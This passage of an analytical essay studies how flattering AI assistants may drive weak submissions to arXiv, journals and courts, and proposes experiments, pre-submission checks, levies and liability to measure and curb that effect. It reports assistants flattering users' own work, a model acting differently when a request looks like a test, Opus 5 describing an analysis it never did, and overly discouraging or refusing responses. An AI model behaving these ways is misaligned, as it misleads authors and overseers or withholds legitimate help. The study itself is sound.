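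Privacy is a more serious concern. People discuss unpublished ideas, legal disputes and security flaws with assistants, and few would want a lab to link those conversations to a journal's decision. But labs do have some data from users who opted in. Anthropic used such data to help train Opus 4.6, and studied the model's behaviour in a pilot with outside users who had also opted in. A lab could ask similar volunteers what they later submitted and publish only totals. Volunteers may differ from other users, but this matters less if the lab randomly decides which of them get the franker version. Editors should never see the conversations, because authors who knew editors might read them would stop voicing doubts to the assistant.

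If universities' habit of counting papers causes most of the harm, critics of AI labs may be focusing on the wrong cause. The evidence from *Organization Science* supports that view for established academics, but it applies less to an amateur with a theory of gravity, who has no promotion committee to satisfy. The argument also depends on how much flattery matters, which only measurement can test. A result close to zero would be useful because institutions could then concentrate on quotas and career incentives instead of flattery.

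Labs also can't control open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If one assistant refuses to help a fraudster, the fraudster can switch to one of these. An author who sincerely wants to know whether a paper is good has no reason to look for a model that will overpraise it. Switching is therefore a bigger problem for rules against fraud than for efforts to reduce flattery, though people rate flattering assistants more highly and may drift toward them without knowing why.

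The strongest objection is that frankness could silence people who have something to contribute. In the earlier illustration, a good paper was worth $5,000 to its field and a ten-minute look cost about $11.50. On those figures, losing one good paper cancels the savings from keeping more than 400 weak ones out of a preprint server's queue. At a journal that would have sent every paper to three reviewers, at $537 per paper, it cancels the savings from about nine. Discouraging amateurs indiscriminately would therefore lose more than it saved at a server like arXiv, even though most of what they send is weak.

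The best reply to the concern that franker assistants would discourage good outsiders is Anthropic's own observation that bad submissions make good outsiders harder to notice. Some institutions have already restricted newcomers because of the volume of submissions, so an unknown author with a sound result would benefit if fewer unsound ones arrived. Whether that benefit outweighs the discouragement depends on how well the assistant tells good work from bad, so any measurement has to count both the good and the bad submissions that a franker assistant prevents.

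A lab that measures the effect of its own flattery has a commercial reason to find that it does no harm, and outsiders cannot easily check a study based on private conversations. The lab could reduce this problem by announcing its methods in advance and letting an institution such as arXiv count the submissions.

### Three ways to measure it

The three designs below are unpublished sketches, although the second builds on AFIM. Outsiders could carry out the first two with ordinary paid access to a model, but the third needs a lab's cooperation.

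**Forecasts of acceptance.** A tester would give an assistant new papers, ask for each one's chance of acceptance at a named venue, and compare the answers with the editors' decisions. The assistant would see every paper twice, in separate conversations, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. Let $\bar f_{\text{own}}$ and $\bar f_{\text{other}}$ be its average forecasts in the two cases, and *a* the share of the papers that editors accepted. Then

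$$\bar f_{\text{own}} - a \;=\; \big(\bar f_{\text{own}} - \bar f_{\text{other}}\big) + \big(\bar f_{\text{other}} - a\big)$$

The left side is the total overestimate that an author hears. The first bracket is flattery, the part that appears only when the user claims the paper, and the second is ordinary misjudgement. If editors accept 25% of the papers and the assistant's average estimate is 45% when the user claims the paper and 32% otherwise, the author hears a figure that is 20 points too high, of which 13 points are flattery and 7 are error. The split matters because flattery and error have different remedies. Mythos 5.2's trouble with novelty would presumably be part of the second bracket.

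An assistant could score perfectly on both brackets by answering 25% every time, so the tester would also have to check that accepted papers got higher forecasts than rejected ones. The papers must be newer than the model's training data, which for Fable 5.1 ends in June 2026. Rejected papers are usually confidential, but STOC plans to publish every submission for 2027, so its decisions would make a convenient first test. Editors' decisions are an imperfect standard, since a forecast that disagrees with them is sometimes right about the paper's merit.

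A second test would record where an assistant sends people. In AFIM's naive class, the right response is to direct a hobbyist away from arXiv, but there is no matching class in which the hobbyist is right. A fuller test would mix weak ideas with a few good ones, all presented in the same amateurish way, and have specialists decide beforehand where each belongs. The right referral might be a textbook, a local mathematician or a forum that welcomes beginners if the idea is weak, or arXiv, with advice on finding an endorser, if it is good.

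Suppose five of 100 ideas are good. One assistant leads users to submit 60 of the weak ideas and four of the good ones to arXiv, and a franker one leads them to submit 20 weak ideas and three good ones. The franker assistant spares moderators 40 weak papers but loses one good one. By the break-even points above, this would leave a preprint server worse off and a journal that sends everything to three reviewers better off. A single score for "discouraging weak submissions" would hide this difference, so the tester should report the numbers of weak and good papers separately.

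**A staggered change to the model.** The first two tests measure advice, and authors may ignore advice. To find out what people do, a lab could introduce a franker version in some places before others and compare submissions. If *Y* is the monthly number of low-merit submissions, the estimated effect is

$$\big(Y^{\text{early}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{early}}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(Y^{\text{late}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{late}}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

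Suppose the number of weak papers sent from the early countries rose from 1,000 a month before the change to 1,040 after it, while the number from the late countries rose from 1,000 to 1,100. The estimate is then that frankness prevented 60 weak papers a month in the early countries. If the gap closes once the late countries get the new version too, it is less likely that something else caused it.

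The two versions would have to be equally good at drafting. New models usually flatter less but also write better, so comparing an old model with its successor would mix two opposing effects. A lab could avoid this by using one model with two sets of instructions. OpenAI's April 2025 update is a poor natural experiment because the company withdrew it before most people could have written a paper.

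Randomising individual users would be more precise than comparing countries, if volunteers agreed to let the lab or the institution match their accounts. arXiv receives about 40,000 papers a month. If every author took part and was assigned to one of two equal groups, each group would submit about 20,000, and chance would make the two totals differ by around 200. The experiment would have a good chance of detecting a drop of about 560 papers, or 2.8%. If only a fifth of authors used the assistant and volunteered, it could reliably detect only drops of about 6% or more. Authors who submit several papers at once would raise these thresholds somewhat. A few months of data from one large server could therefore show whether flattery causes a tenth of submissions or almost none.

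Real submissions have another advantage over simulated ones. An assistant may behave differently when a request looks like a test, and an ordinary user's request for help with a manuscript is unlikely to look like one.

### Franker assistants and checks before submission

The simplest change is to make frank assessment the default. Naveed and Fain's accuracy instructions roughly halved the effect of claiming authorship but somewhat reduced users' trust.

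Anthropic's cards point to discouragement as a second drawback. Anthropic scores its models for condescension and for being a "wet blanket", meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" on flattery, with a caveat about wet-blanket responses. In July, it found Opus 5 slightly more condescending than the comparison models, which matched informal complaints from staff. The September model flattered less than its predecessors, but was less warm and more of a wet blanket than Mythos 5.

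These changes suggest that labs find it hard to reduce either flattery or condescension without increasing the other. They do not prove that reducing flattery causes condescension, because they are small and the models differ in many other ways. Condescension could discourage a talented beginner without telling them anything about their paper, and a crank may dismiss it as the usual arrogance of experts.

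Rehani and colleagues found that readers associated excitement with favourable views of a chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while uncritical agreement had mixed associations. A lab might therefore keep an assistant's enthusiasm and remove its uncritical agreement without losing many users. The researchers are less optimistic, because chatbots that scored high for flattery also came across as more empathetic. They suspect that the warmth people want may be part of what makes an assistant flattering.

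Their result also suggests that quiet agreement with a mistaken premise will survive if labs follow users' reactions. Companies have a commercial reason to remove grovelling, which readers disliked, but less reason to remove this kind of agreement. For an editor it is the worse fault, because an author can come away from a conversation with no grovelling and still hold a false belief.

A more targeted change would add a check only when a user is about to submit something. Requests for a cover letter, a journal's formatting rules or an arXiv category would be good signs of this. The assistant could then offer to assess the manuscript in a fresh conversation that doesn't reveal whose work it is. This would automate the test that eggsyntax recommends to people who think they have made a discovery. It would interrupt few people, since most conversations never lead to a submission.

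The check should give reasons that an author can verify, such as an earlier paper with the same result or the line where a proof fails. With only a verdict, authors would have to trust one AI judgement over another, and models sometimes express unjustified confidence. When reviewing Opus 5's training, Anthropic found cases where the model guessed an answer to a puzzle and then described an analysis it never did. The check would probably be weakest at judging novelty, so it would catch false papers more reliably than trivial ones.

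The surveys of Google's Paper Assistant Tool covered revisions but not decisions to hold a paper back. The staggered design could measure those decisions if a lab offered the check to a random half of its users. It would also show whether people accept the offer, which matters because the authors who are most confident in their work may be the most likely to decline.

### Payments, levies and liability

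Institutions would still have plenty to read even if AI assistants were much franker, and AI companies could help pay for that work. Some already give help in kind, such as Google's tool for ICLR authors and Anthropic's scan of curl. But the scan also gave curl's small team more reports to assess. A company would relieve maintainers more by paying someone to assess and fix the problems its tools find.

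Funding moderation would not take much money by the industry's standards. At the US reviewers' wage, spending ten minutes on every paper arXiv received in September 2026 would cost about $466,000. Finding enough people who can judge the papers would be harder than finding the money. An institution that depended on an AI company's grant might also hesitate to publish figures that embarrassed the company.

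A fixed grant compensates institutions, but it gives the company no reason to reduce flattery because the amount stays the same however many weak papers arrive. Economists usually recommend a levy on pollution equal to the harm it causes, so that the polluter gains by reducing it. A similar levy on flattery would require an estimate of how many submissions it causes. Charging for every AI-assisted paper instead would penalise companies for helping good authors, who would probably pay higher prices as a result.

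Suppose the staggered experiment showed that flattery caused 60 weak submissions a month to a preprint server. At $11.50 each, the levy would come to $690 a month. Even a thousand times that amount might not outweigh what a lab gains when users return more often to an assistant that flatters them. A levy set at the cost of moderation could be fair and still do very little to change labs' behavior. It would have more effect if it covered full peer review, court time and opponents' legal fees, which cost far more per submission.

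Liability would make AI companies pay for harm after it occurs. Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI is the nearest example, because the insurer was not the user. The insurer wants OpenAI to cover what it spent responding to filings that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged and drafted. A court can examine the conversation behind a single dispute, even though chat logs are normally private. But the insurer still has to show that OpenAI is legally responsible for the user's decision to file, and that she would not have filed without ChatGPT.

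Few screening institutions could bring such a case. Nippon Life can trace its legal costs to one person's filings, but a moderator loses ten minutes to each of many strangers, and nobody will ever see most of their conversations with AI. Liability might also make labs too cautious. A company that risked paying for every hopeless lawsuit could have its assistant refuse to discuss legal claims, which would most hurt people with sound claims and no lawyer.
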